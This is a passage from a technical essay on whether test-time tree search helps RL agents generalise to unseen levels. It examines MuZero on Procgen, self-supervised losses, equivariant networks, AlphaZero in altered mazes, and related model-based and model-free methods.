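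Ankesh Anand replied that QL differed greatly from a typical Q-learning agent. Its network had ten residual blocks, whereas common implementations have a few convolutional layers. QL used each stored sample about 20 times on average and trained on batches of 1,024. Like MuZero, it predicted rewards and values as probabilities over a range of possible numbers. It also had the small one-step model. Anand guessed that the larger network and heavier reuse of data mattered most. He added that the contest might have used easy mode. Schulman found the answer "very insightful" and did not pursue it further.

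The contest differed in other ways too. Schulman says agents had 8 million steps and 200 training levels. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the first round gave one extra test game as much weight as the 16 public games combined. A method that suits 30 million frames and a large network might well lose under those rules.

Anand's explanation is reasonable, but it is a guess, and the paper has no experiment with a smaller network or less data reuse. MuZero's lead over published model-free agents is weak evidence that search helps, because QL gets half of MuZero's 0.28 gain over PPO on unseen levels with neither a five-step model nor tree search.

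Schulman had also objected that with only 500 levels, overfitting limits the scores, so comparing how many frames agents need to learn means little. Anand answered that they had also run MuZero on the full range of levels, where it still seemed to need fewer frames than PPO.

### The missing test

Testing the trained MuZero agents with search switched off, on both training and unseen levels, would isolate the effect of search without any new training. Schrittwieser and colleagues already made this comparison in Ms. Pacman. Given Keshari's results, the agent without search should be tested twice, once sampling moves from the prior and once always taking the prior's most probable move.

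In later work up to December 2026, I found no Procgen experiment that turns search off only at test time, though one may exist. The closest published studies address other questions.

Deac, Weber and Papamakarios (2023), in *Equivariant MuZero*, trained MuZero agents on 500 Chaser mazes and tested them on the same mazes, on rotated copies and on entirely different ones. Their equivariant networks treat a rotated maze as the same problem, and they prove that if every network has this property, the moves chosen by the search have it too. Most of the equivariant Chaser agent's networks had the property, but its policy network did not. This agent consistently outscored standard MuZero. The result shows how much changing the networks can help on unseen mazes, but it doesn't measure the value of search, since both agents searched.

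*CLAW* (2026) plans at test time in three Procgen games, Climber, Jumper and Ninja. Its model learns from videos of an agent acting at random. The planner then has to reach a target screen image produced by taking 15 random actions from the starting point. This tests whether planning with the model can reach nearby goals, but it does not measure whether planning would earn a higher score in the game.

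*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses a learned model only to train the agent, not to search at test time. It trains the model on 200 levels per game, freezes it, and has the agent practise inside it before facing unseen levels.

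## What raises Procgen scores besides search

On unseen Procgen levels, MuZero scored only 0.05 higher than the matched Q-learning agent with a five-step model. Anand and colleagues got larger gains by keeping MuZero's tree search the same and changing what its networks learned from. An extra training loss added up to 0.14 to the score on unseen levels, and more training levels could add even more.

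### Three extra losses

Anand and colleagues added one of three self-supervised losses to MuZero's usual loss. Each trains the model to predict something about future screens. The dynamics network runs forward from a stored position, as in ordinary training, and the extra loss compares the predicted states with the screens that actually followed.

With the reconstruction loss, a decoder network turns the internal state into an image and compares it with the real one. The usual version averages the squared errors over the whole image. Anand and colleagues added the largest single error:

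$$L_{\text{recon}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_i (X_i-Y_i)^2 + \max_i\,(X_i-Y_i)^2$$

Here $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the brightness of one colour at one pixel in the two images, and $|X|$ is the number of such values. If the player's character covers 1% of the screen, a decoder can leave it out and still have a small average error, but the second term penalises that omission heavily.

The contrastive loss works with short summaries instead of images. A small network turns the imagined state at step $n$ into a vector $x_n$ of 256 numbers, which should match the vector $y_n$ computed from the real image at that step. It should also differ from the vectors $y_j$ of other images in the training batch. The core of the loss is

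$$L_{\text{contr}} = -\ln \frac{e^{\cos(x_n,\,y_n)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(x_n,\,y_j)/0.1}}$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the sum covers the right answer and the wrong ones.

The self-predictive loss doesn't use the wrong answers. It passes $x_n$ through one more layer to get $p_n$, scales $p_n$ and $y_n$ to length 1, and penalises the squared distance between them. The squared distance equals $2-2\cos(p_n,y_n)$, so this loss again depends only on the vectors' directions.

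In all three cases, the gradient runs back from the imagined state through the dynamics network to the encoder. It doesn't directly train the layers that produce the policy prior and the value, but it changes the internal states those layers receive. In the contrastive and self-predictive losses, a periodically refreshed copy of the network computes $y_n$, and no gradient passes through that copy. Otherwise the agent could satisfy the self-predictive loss by giving every image the same vector.

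### Scores with the search unchanged

All four agents below had the same training levels, number of frames and search budget as MuZero in the Q-learning comparison.

| | Training levels | Unseen levels | Lowest and highest run, unseen | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.48–0.55 | 5 |
| With reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54–0.75 | 5 |
| With contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.61–0.65 | 3 |
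| With self-predictive loss | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.57–0.64 | 3 |

Each self-supervised loss adds about twice as much to the score on unseen levels as on training levels, whereas the step from Q-learning with a model to full MuZero added more on training levels. When Anand and colleagues compared agents at equal training scores, those with a self-supervised loss generally did better on unseen levels. So the losses improve generalization as well as speeding up learning. With the contrastive loss, MuZero needed 10 million frames to match the final score of the plain version.

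Every run with the contrastive or self-predictive loss beat every run of plain MuZero. The runs with the reconstruction loss varied a lot, and their scores overlapped with those of plain MuZero.

The contrastive loss raised the score on unseen levels from 0.17 to 0.94 in Plunder, a game about shooting at ships, and by at least 0.45 in Chaser, Jumper and Climber. Together, these four gains exceed the net gain across all games, because scores fell in some other games, including Dodgeball, which dropped from 0.77 to 0.29.

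None of the losses solved Maze or Heist. Depending on the loss, MuZero succeeded on 17% to 29% of unseen Maze levels and 6% to 13% of unseen Heist levels. It still did worse than a policy that can't see the screen. If search fails in these two games because the model is poor, these losses didn't improve the model enough.

The benefit of these added losses also depends on the kind of generalisation. Anand and colleagues trained agents on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm and tested them on tasks with new goals and rewards. Plain MuZero succeeded 26.5% of the time. Adding the reconstruction loss made little difference (25.0%), and the other two losses lowered the rate to about 17%.

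The weight given to each loss may also matter. In *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, Popovici (2025) trained MuZero on three Atari games with only about 100,000 interactions each. A loss similar to the self-predictive one helped in some games, but reconstruction did not. Both losses were very sensitive to their weights. Anand and colleagues used a single weight per loss across all the Procgen games, so different weights might change which loss scores highest.

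### More training levels

The number of training levels had the largest effect in the study. The table gives average scores on unseen levels, with plain MuZero's training score for comparison.

| Training levels | MuZero, training | MuZero, unseen | Reconstruction, unseen | Contrastive, unseen | Self-predictive, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
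| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

As the number of training levels grows from ten to unlimited, plain MuZero's score on unseen levels rises from 0.07 to 0.68, while its training score hardly changes. With only ten levels, the agent learns almost nothing that carries over to new ones. Going from 500 levels to an unlimited supply adds 0.18 to the unseen-level score, more than any one of the three losses adds at 500 levels.

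The losses barely help when the agent trains on only ten levels. It can presumably predict the screens of so few mazes from memory, so predicting them teaches it little about mazes in general.

With unlimited training levels, training and unseen levels don't really differ, since both come fresh from the generator. The losses still raise scores by 0.12 to 0.25 in this setting, so part of their benefit must come from helping MuZero learn the games better, not only from helping it generalise better from a limited set of levels.

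At 10 and 100 levels, each score comes from one run per game. With unlimited levels, plain MuZero and the reconstruction agent had two runs each, and the other two agents had one each. The 0.93 for reconstruction is therefore uncertain, especially as the reconstruction runs at 500 levels ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. The benefit of adding levels is much more certain, because all four agents improve with every increase in levels, usually by a wide margin.

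We can learn little about search from the level experiment, because Anand and colleagues didn't repeat it with the Q-learning agents. If test-time search corrects mistakes, MuZero's lead over Q-learning might be largest after training on only 10 or 100 levels. But the model would also be worst with so few levels, so the lead could just as easily disappear.

### Better search or better internal states?

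A self-supervised loss could raise scores by making the learned model accurate enough to search with. It could also give the policy and value layers more useful internal states, which would help even without search. Anand and colleagues blame a poor model for MuZero's results in the games where it did far worse than Q-learning.

The table shows scores on unseen levels of six games, with two Q-learning agents for comparison.

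| Game | Q-learning with model | Same, with reconstruction | MuZero | MuZero, reconstruction | MuZero, contrastive | MuZero, self-predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Chaser | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Plunder | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Jumper | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Miner | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
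| Heist | −0.17 | 0.05 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.16 |

Fruitbot fits the poor-model explanation best. It is the only game where MuZero scores below even the plain Q-learning agent on unseen levels, and reconstruction closes much of the gap. But every version of MuZero scores below plain Q-learning's 0.69, so something besides a poor model probably also lowers MuZero's score.

Chaser is harder to explain this way, because reconstruction did not raise the score there even though the images decoded from MuZero's internal states now showed where the player would be several steps ahead. The decoded images may come from a run that scored better than the median, but a model can apparently predict the player's position without making the agent play well. The contrastive and self-predictive losses, which helped a lot in Chaser and Plunder, may have improved the model in ways the decoded images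 don't show, or they may mainly have helped the policy and value layers.

The Q-learning agents provide better evidence because they never look more than one step ahead. Adding a reconstruction loss raised the average score of Q-learning with a model by 0.09, from 0.45 to 0.54. MuZero gained a similar 0.07 from the same loss, so the loss can help without tree search. Part of its benefit to Q-learning might still come from better one-step predictions, which the agent uses to compare actions.

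Much of what search seemed to contribute in Jumper can come from better internal states instead. MuZero's lead over Q-learning on unseen levels, which had looked like some of the best evidence for search, shrinks from 0.23 to 0.11 when both agents have the reconstruction loss. Q-learning with reconstruction also scores twice as much as MuZero without it.

In Miner, reconstruction raised MuZero's score from 0.59 to 0.85 but did not improve Q-learning's. Reconstruction may have helped MuZero by making its model more accurate and its search more effective. The difference could also come from MuZero's policy network or its sampling of moves, which the Q-learning agent lacks.

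A cleaner test would take agents trained with and without a self-supervised loss, freeze them, and have each play the same unseen levels with search and with the policy prior alone. If $S$ is the score, the quantity to measure is

$$\Delta = \big(S_{\text{loss, search}} - S_{\text{loss, prior}}\big) - \big(S_{\text{plain, search}} - S_{\text{plain, prior}}\big)$$

Suppose plain MuZero scores 0.50 with search and 0.47 without it, and the self-predictive agent scores 0.64 with search. If the self-predictive agent scores 0.61 without search, $\Delta$ is zero and the loss has raised the score equally with and without search. If it scores 0.54, $\Delta$ is 0.07, so half of the agent's 0.14 improvement depends on searching at test time.

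This test would miss any benefit from better search during training, because the prior would already include it. To look for that benefit, an experimenter could stop the self-supervised gradient before it reaches the encoder, so that the loss directly trains only the dynamics network. If most of the improvement remained, it would probably come from the model's use in search. Adding the contrastive and self-predictive losses to the Q-learning agent would also help, since Anand and colleagues gave it only the reconstruction loss.

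### Building in rotations

Equivariant MuZero, by Deac and colleagues, also keeps the search and changes the networks. When a maze is turned 90 degrees clockwise, moving down becomes moving left. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, while the equivariant agent has it built in for all four orientations.

Its encoder applies one network $h$ to the maze $X$ in each orientation and keeps the four results in order. Leaving out the part that encodes actions, the internal state is

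$$E(X) = \big(h(X),\; h(RX),\; h(R^2X),\; h(R^3X)\big)$$

where $R$ is a 90-degree turn. Turning the maze changes the internal state to $\big(h(RX), h(R^2X), h(R^3X), h(X)\big)$, which contains the same four pieces, shifted by one place. The dynamics network treats the pieces alike and keeps their order. The reward and value networks add them up, so the order makes no difference to their output. The policy network averages four sets of action probabilities after turning the actions to match, so its preferences turn with the maze.

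It isn't obvious that the agent's final move will turn with the maze, because MuZero acts on the result of a search. Deac and colleagues prove it by comparing the search tree for a maze with the tree for the rotated maze, one simulation at a time:

1. Before the first simulation, all visit counts and values in both trees are zero, so the trees match.
2. If they match after some number of simulations, each action in one tree has the same pUCT score as the rotated action in the other. The next simulation therefore takes corresponding paths.
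3. The new nodes at the end of those paths are rotated copies with the same predicted rewards and value. The backup adds equal amounts to both trees, so they still match.

When two actions tie for the highest score, a fixed rule such as "prefer left" would break the symmetry, so Deac and colleagues propose choosing between them at random.

The agents trained on five Minipacman mazes and were tested on the same mazes with new starting positions, on rotated copies, and on different mazes. The equivariant agent earned the same average reward on the rotated copies as on the originals, as expected from the proof. It also did well on the different mazes, which the proof doesn't cover. Standard MuZero's reward dropped significantly on both the rotated copies and the different mazes.

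When Deac and colleagues replaced the equivariant encoder with an ordinary one, performance fell to the level of standard MuZero. Replacing the equivariant policy network made little difference. This may be why the Chaser agent did well despite its ordinary policy network, which they used because that game has a more complex set of actions.

In Minipacman, the differences between agents shrank when all of them trained on at least 20 times as many mazes, so built-in symmetry seems to replace some of the variety that more levels would supply. It helps only in games that have that symmetry. CoinRun, for example, lacks rotational symmetry because it has gravity.

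### Model-free agents on Maze and Heist

Some agents without a learned model or tree search also generalise well. The closest comparison with MuZero is UCB-DrAC+PLR, which alters the training images and chooses which levels to train on. Anand and colleagues list its score on unseen levels as 0.485, nearly the same as plain MuZero's 0.50, though UCB-DrAC+PLR trained for 200 million frames and MuZero for 30 million.

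ExpGen stands out in Maze and Heist, the games where MuZero did so badly. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues introduced this agent in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), based on the observation that exploring is harder to memorise than a route to a reward. They trained one policy purely to explore, rewarding it for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen in the episode. After training on 200 mazes, its exploration score was 1.7% lower on unseen mazes than on the training mazes. The score of a policy trained to reach the cheese dropped by 38.8%.

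ExpGen combines the explorer with ten policies trained on the game's own reward. On a new level, it follows the ten policies when enough of them agree on an action. Otherwise, the explorer takes over for a random number of steps, which may bring the agent to a place where enough policies agree.

| Success on unseen levels, easy mode | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 56% | 66% | 83% |
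| Heist | 24% | 45% | 74% |

LEEP is an earlier method that also trains several policies but acts more randomly when they disagree.

These figures are not directly comparable with MuZero's 25% in Maze and 6% in Heist, because ExpGen trained on 200 easy-mode levels for 25 million steps, while MuZero trained on 500 hard-mode levels, which include larger mazes. Simple baselines allow a rough comparison. MuZero did worse than a policy that receives no screen input, while ExpGen succeeded in Heist more than twice as often as the random agent Keshari tested in easy mode.

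ExpGen also does extra work at test time, but it explores the real level instead of a learned model. It finds walls by running into them, so it can't be wrong about where they are. However, exploring uses real moves, and a bad one may be irreversible. Zisselman and colleagues warn about this for settings where a wrong action can lead to disaster. Exploring is fairly harmless in Maze, so the method suits that game well.

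In many other games, exploring does little to raise scores. ExpGen built on PPO scored 6.0 in BigFish, compared with 18.5 for IDAAC, a method that tries to make the policy ignore irrelevant features of a level. Combining ExpGen with IDAAC matched IDAAC's BigFish score and gave the best average across all 16 games.

Zisselman and colleagues also show why learning to ignore irrelevant features works poorly in Maze. They hid the walls and the goal, leaving almost nothing in the image to overfit to, and trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes. It solved 85% of them, apparently by bumping into walls until it recognised the maze, but did no better than a random policy on new ones.

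### Procgen results from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent Procgen agent is hard to name because studies use such different settings. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes close to the MuZero setting, with 500 hard-mode levels and 50 million steps, but covers only eight games and compares its method with PPO and DAAC, two model-free agents. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses 200 easy-mode levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* trains on recordings of expert, mediocre and random play.

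In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) used an automated process to discover the learning rule itself. A neural network defines the loss that agents train on, and the process improves this network according to how well the agents learn. Oh and colleagues discovered one such rule on Atari games and then used it to train agents on Procgen. They report that their rules match or beat leading methods on several benchmarks, and they describe no tree search. The Procgen games were new to the learning rule, which is different from testing a trained agent on unseen levels.

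Dreamer is the best-known recent agent with a learned model. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained it for 50 million steps on hard-mode Procgen with unlimited levels. It outperformed PPO and two specialised model-free agents, PPG and Rainbow. Dreamer uses its model only for training. The model generates sequences of up to 16 steps, which Dreamer uses to improve its policy. It then plays by sampling from that policy without looking ahead.

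Hafner and colleagues also ran a kind of gradient experiment that we lack for MuZero. On 14 varied tasks, they stopped either the reconstruction gradient or the reward and value gradients from shaping Dreamer's internal states. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradient. This fits the strong result for MuZero with reconstruction and unlimited levels. Dreamer never searches before a move, so test-time search can't explain why reconstruction helps it.

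## AlphaZero in mazes altered after training

When MuZero fails on an unseen maze, its learned model, value function and policy prior may all be wrong. Tamassia and Böhmer used AlphaZero, which searches with the exact rules, to study what search can do when only the policy and value function are out of date. They trained AlphaZero on a small maze, moved the gaps in the walls, and gave the search the rules of the altered maze.

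### Moving the gaps

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid with two walls across it, and each wall has one gap. The agent can move in four directions, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of 0.95. The network receives only the agent's two coordinates.

Tamassia and Böhmer trained ten agents on a maze with the first gap on the left and the second on the right, and ten on its mirror image. The agents used 64 simulations per move. After training, the researchers froze the networks and moved one gap or both. Moving both produces the mirror image of the training maze, which reverses the best route.

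Standard search did badly on the reversed mazes, and relatively large search budgets did not help. Removing the policy prior raised scores in some of the mazes where only one gap had moved, but the scores were still far below those of the researchers' own method, Extra-Deep Planning. Even without the prior, the value function still draws the search towards the old gap.

The standard search failed in the altered mazes even after Tamassia and Böhmer tuned its exploration constant for them. Values of 0 to 0.1 worked best.

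### A blocked door

Correct rules are not enough. For example, suppose the agent stands at a doorway that was open in training and is now a wall. The value function still assigns this cell 0.9, roughly the value of being two steps from the goal. The only route left is a detour of about 12 steps, worth 0.54.

The search tries the door and bumps into it. The agent is still in the same cell, and because the network sees only coordinates, it rates the cell at 0.9 again. The bump has cost one step of discounting, so the move is now worth 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, which still beats the detour. After $k$ bumps in a row, the path is worth

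$$0.9 \times 0.95^k$$

This value is 0.567 after nine hits and 0.539 after ten, so a single path has to hit the door ten times before it looks worse than the detour. The false value shrinks by only 5% per step, the same rate as in the worst-case bound for lookahead.

AlphaZero averages the results of its simulations, which delays the correction further. If each simulation adds one more bump to the same path, the average still includes the early, optimistic results.

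| Bumps | Value of the longest path | Average over all simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| 5 | 0.696 | 0.774 |
| 10 | 0.539 | 0.686 |
| 20 | 0.323 | 0.549 |
| 21 | 0.307 | 0.537 |

The average takes 21 simulations to fall below 0.54.

A corner is much worse, because two moves bump into a wall. In the tree, every sequence of these two moves is a separate path, so there are 1,024 paths of ten bumps. Even a search that judged each move by its best path would need 2,046 simulations to bring all of these paths below 0.54. Stepping away and back adds more paths.

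### Three changes to the search

Extra-Deep Planning uses the same trained networks as standard AlphaZero but changes how the search spends its simulations.

Selection is greedy because the exploration constant is zero, so the search follows the moves with the highest estimated values and builds a narrow, deep tree. The tree extends far along the old route and may reach the new wall while the agent is still some distance away.

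After each move, the search keeps the part of the tree starting at the agent's new position and adds to it, whereas standard AlphaZero builds a new tree. This preserves more of the tree when the tree is narrow. In an 85-node tree, one move preserves 21 nodes if every non-leaf node has four branches, and 84 if the nodes form a single path.

The search prunes loops. When a simulation reaches a state already on its path from the root, the search gives the new node a value of zero and never again tries the move that led there from the parent node.

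In the blocked-door example, the first bump returns the agent to a cell already on the path, so the bump gets a value of zero instead of 0.855, and one simulation achieves what otherwise takes ten. In the corner, two simulations eliminate both bumps, and the search also prunes any path that steps away and comes back. No path can be longer than the number of open cells, so the search eventually exhausts the paths that stay in a dead end.

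Tamassia and Böhmer report that Extra-Deep Planning reached optimal performance in every altered maze and solved both reversed ones even with a small budget. The master's thesis behind the paper, Tamassia's *Change of Plans! Adaptive AlphaZero Planning Methods for Novel Test Environments* (2025), reports a weaker result for agents trained on the left-right maze and tested on the right-left one. Extra-Deep Planning came close to the optimum there only with large budgets, though every other method scored zero.

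The thesis version also gives more weight to estimates with high values and low variance when it combines them in the tree. This change can't explain the result, because standard search with the same change still scored about zero on the reversed mazes.

### Removing one change at a time

Tamassia and Böhmer tested the contribution of each change by removing it from the full method on the two reversed mazes.

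| Change removed | Effect with small budgets | Effect with large budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection (exploration constant of 1 instead of 0) | clearly worse | less harm |
| Keeping the tree | worse still | less harm |
| Loop pruning | score near zero | score near zero |

Larger budgets can partly replace the first two changes but not loop pruning. The researchers investigated why by mapping the cells that a 512-node tree visited from one position in the right-left maze. Without pruning, the search kept planning towards the right-hand corner, where the gap had been in training, and never explored beyond the wall. With pruning, it spread across the maze, found the goal and used most of its remaining simulations on the path to it.

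The ablation shows that Extra-Deep Planning needs loop pruning in these mazes. But it never removed the other two changes together, so it doesn't show how well ordinary AlphaZero would do with pruning alone.

### Larger grids and a car

In the thesis, Tamassia trained agents on empty grids, then tested them on harder layouts with walls added. Extra-Deep Planning was almost optimal even with small budgets when the agent had to weave around long walls, on both 8-by-8 and 16-by-16 grids. It did poorly on a 16-by-16 grid with a narrow entrance beside a deep dead end, and only began to improve at the largest budget tested. A large dead end contains many paths that never repeat a cell, which may be why pruning helped less.

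Another of the thesis's methods, Penalty-Driven Deep Planning, solved that grid when it had enough simulations. It looks for signs that the value function is out of date. If a path makes $t$ normal moves and then bumps into a wall until move $n$, its estimated value falls to a fraction of what the network predicted at the start:

$$\frac{\text{value after } n \text{ moves}}{\text{value predicted at the start}} = \gamma^{\,n-t}$$

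With a discount of 0.95 and a tolerance of 8%, two bumps are enough for the search to detect a problem, since 0.95² is about 0.90. The search then subtracts a penalty from the value of the cell where the problem began. In the altered mazes, this method matched or beat standard search but generally scored well below Extra-Deep Planning.

Tamassia also tested a simulated car that had to reach a goal past parked cars that were absent in training. A car's exact position and speed rarely repeat, so the search treated two states as the same if they were close enough. Extra-Deep Planning again clearly beat standard search. However, someone has to choose this threshold, and a loose one could prune useful paths.

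### What the agent cannot see

The network receives only coordinates, so it can't detect that the walls have moved, and it gives each position the same value and action probabilities as in the original maze. The experiment therefore tests how search copes with outdated knowledge, not how well the network would generalise from a picture of the maze. An agent on a new Procgen level, by contrast, can see the layout and may adjust its initial estimates before searching.

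Seeing the change could also make the network's predictions worse. Tamassia points out that a network that has never seen an obstacle might predict badly everywhere when given an image containing one. In the altered mazes, the errors are more limited because the values the agent learned in training are correct again once it is past the last moved gap. The search only has to reach that point.

MuZero would face a further problem in these mazes, because a model learned only from the original maze would predict that the agent can still walk through the old gap. The predicted path would never bump into the wall, so the search would have no loop to prune. Even if the model did predict a bump, it might not return exactly the same internal state, and the search would then need a similarity threshold like the one used for the car.

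The mazes are also small and deterministic, which suits loop pruning. On a slippery floor, a good move can leave the agent where it started, and giving that outcome a value of zero would make the move look bad. Some tasks require going back, for instance to collect more of a resource. Moving enemies pose a different problem. They make exact loops rare, because a player who returns to the same cell is usually in a new state.

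### Brick Tic-Tac-Toe

*Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) describes a related experiment with AlphaZero on a 7-by-7 board, where players try to get four in a row and a brick blocks one square. The first player can always force a win, wherever the brick is. The network receives the brick's position as a separate input, so its input shows what has changed.

AlphaZero trained with the brick in the centre, using 100 simulations per move. Playing first, it then beat a strong hand-written program in all 100 games, even with search switched off. When the brick was moved one square diagonally, AlphaZero lost all 100 games with no search, with 100 simulations and with 1,000. These lopsided scores suggest that the players repeated much the same game, so 100 losses may be little more informative than one.

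A broader test covered all 49 brick positions, with ten games each. The table shows how often AlphaZero won as first player.

| Brick positions used in training | 100 simulations | 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 90.4% | 98.6% |

More search clearly helped in these mazes. Running ten times as many simulations added 46 percentage points for the agent trained on one position. Training on two more positions, with no extra search at test time, added 62 points and kept the time per move at about 6 seconds, compared with 55 for the longer search. Variety in training also made a large difference on Procgen. Tan and Motani did not run the agents without search across all 49 positions, so the table doesn't show how much the first 100 simulations contribute.

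Ordinary tree search, using 1,000 simulations with random playouts and no network, won 9 of 100 games on the board where AlphaZero won none. The trained network may therefore have made the search worse there. The comparison is shaky because the paper lists identical win counts for ordinary tree search on both boards, which would be a surprising coincidence if the games were separate.

AlphaZero-like agents can also fail when the rules and the board stay the same. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added meaningless moves to Go positions and looked for cases where the agent then made a mistake obvious to a beginner. Amateur players confirmed the mistake in 90% of the examples found. Since the researchers searched for failures, this figure doesn't measure how often an agent would blunder in ordinary unfamiliar positions.

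### Keeping old values outside the tree

Extra-Deep Planning still relies on the old value function inside its search. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, instead run a fresh tree search with random playouts and the exact new rules. Only afterwards do they mix its estimate $G$ with the value $Q_{\text{old}}$ that a Q-network learned before the change. The agent picks the action with the highest

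$$\alpha\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,G(s,a)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the agent relies entirely on its old values, and with $\alpha = 0$ it relies on the new search. Before acting, it tries several settings of $\alpha$ in the updated simulator and keeps the best.

The table gives some of the average scores after the change.

| Changed task | Old Q-network | AlphaZero | Fresh search | Mixture |
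|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, slightly slippery | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Frozen Lake, very slippery | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Cart Pole, gravity about 5 times normal | 22 | 1,920 | 779 | 2,500 |
| Cart Pole, pole 12 times as heavy | 1,250 | 2,093 | 803 | 1,716 |

AlphaZero's outdated networks helped its search in Cart Pole but severely hurt it on the very slippery lake, where the same kind of search without networks did nearly eight times as well.

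The exploration setting may explain part of AlphaZero's failure in Frozen Lake. Pettet and colleagues report an exploration constant of 50, while returns in Frozen Lake lie between 0 and 1. Unless the search rescaled its values, the bonus from the prior would have outweighed almost any value the search found. Consistent with this, AlphaZero's scores there stay close to those of the old Q-network. A constant near zero, like the one in Extra-Deep Planning, might have given a very different result.

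The paper also proves that if the old values are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ and the new estimates by at most $\delta$, the mixture is wrong by at most $\alpha\varepsilon + (1-\alpha)\delta$. The mixture picks the best action whenever this bound is less than half the gap in value between the best action and the second best. The bound is always lowest at $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, so it can't explain why an $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 did best on the slippery lake. The two sets of errors probably partly cancelled there.

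Almost all these methods need an accurate simulator of the changed environment. Pettet and colleagues added noise to their simulator in Cart Pole, and the mixture still beat AlphaZero in most settings. *Act as You Learn* (2024) instead has the agent learn the new rules while it acts. Its tree search is cautious where the agent's knowledge may be out of date and less so where it has gathered new experience. MuZero's model stays fixed after training, so bumping into a moved wall would not update the model used in its search.

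## Adding search at test time to agents trained without it

The 2020 ablation of MuZero measured only what test-time search adds to an agent that has already learned from search. Agents trained without search allow a cleaner test, because any gain from adding search comes entirely from its use at test time.

An ideal experiment would train a policy without search, freeze it, and test it on unseen levels both with and without search in a learned model. None of the closest studies does all of this. Some test familiar tasks, one lets agents retry the real task instead of searching a model, and those that use new mazes don't test the same agent without search.

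### Tree search on top of Q-learning

*Q-Learning with World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) added tree search to two existing Q-learning methods, EXPO and RLPD. The agents control a simulated robot arm that must lift an object, move a can, fit a square nut onto a peg, or build a stand and hang a tool on it. They learn from human demonstrations and their own attempts, and earn a reward only for finishing the task. Each agent has a policy, which proposes actions, and a critic, which is a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$.

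The version with search is called QWM. Its learned model is a small network that predicts how the positions of the arm and objects change after an action. The researchers trained the model on the demonstrations and then kept it fixed. An arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the search can't try every action. Before each move, it does the following:

1. The policy proposes eight actions for the current state $s_0$.
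2. The model predicts the next state $s_1$ for each action.
3. The policy proposes further actions in the predicted states, and the critic scores them. The search continues only from the path with the best scores so far.
4. The search carries these scores back to the first eight actions, and the agent picks one with a high total.

The total for a first action $a$ is

$$\text{score}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s_0,a) + \lambda\,V(s_1)\big)$$

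where the search computes $V(s_1)$ in a similar way from the next set of actions. The weight $\lambda$ is small. The listed setting is 0.1, and 0.2 worked best when the researchers varied it.

A small $\lambda$ limits both the damage from model errors and the search's ability to correct the critic's mistakes. If finishing the task earns a reward of 1, values range from 0 to 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, looking ahead can't reverse a gap of more than 0.2 between the critic's estimates for two actions. The search therefore mainly helps choose between actions the critic rates similarly, and an agent whose critic was badly wrong on an unseen level would probably gain little from it.

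Dong and colleagues keep the tree shallow to limit how much model errors accumulate. Two levels generally worked best, since one level didn't look far enough ahead to tell the actions apart. The listed settings for the main experiments give a depth of four, but with such a small $\lambda$ the deepest levels have little effect. Proposing too many actions sometimes hurt performance, probably because the search then more often picked actions whose value it had overestimated.

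QWM also uses search to choose actions during training, so it isn't a pure case of test-time search. Search determines what data QWM learns from, but it doesn't compute the training targets. The policy and critic learn only from what really happened.

The researchers ran QWM with search only during data collection, only at evaluation, and in both, to separate the two effects. Using search in both gave the fastest and most consistent learning. The evaluation-only version was the one trained without search, but the researchers report the results as learning curves and give no number for how much this version gained. The results suggest that test-time search gives some further benefit to an agent that already searched while collecting data.

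On LIBERO, a second set of robot tasks, QWM clearly beat EXPO on some of the five tasks, but test-time search can't have contributed to these gains. The agent there sees camera images, and its model is a video generator with about five billion parameters. Searching with such a large model took so much compute that the researchers used search only to collect data.

QWM also learned much faster than EfficientZero V2, a relative of MuZero that trains on its search results. But QWM made 20 network updates per environment step and EfficientZero V2 made 0.4, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of search. All of these experiments tested agents on the same tasks they were trained on, so the gains don't show whether search can correct an agent's mistakes on unseen levels.

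### Retrying in the real task

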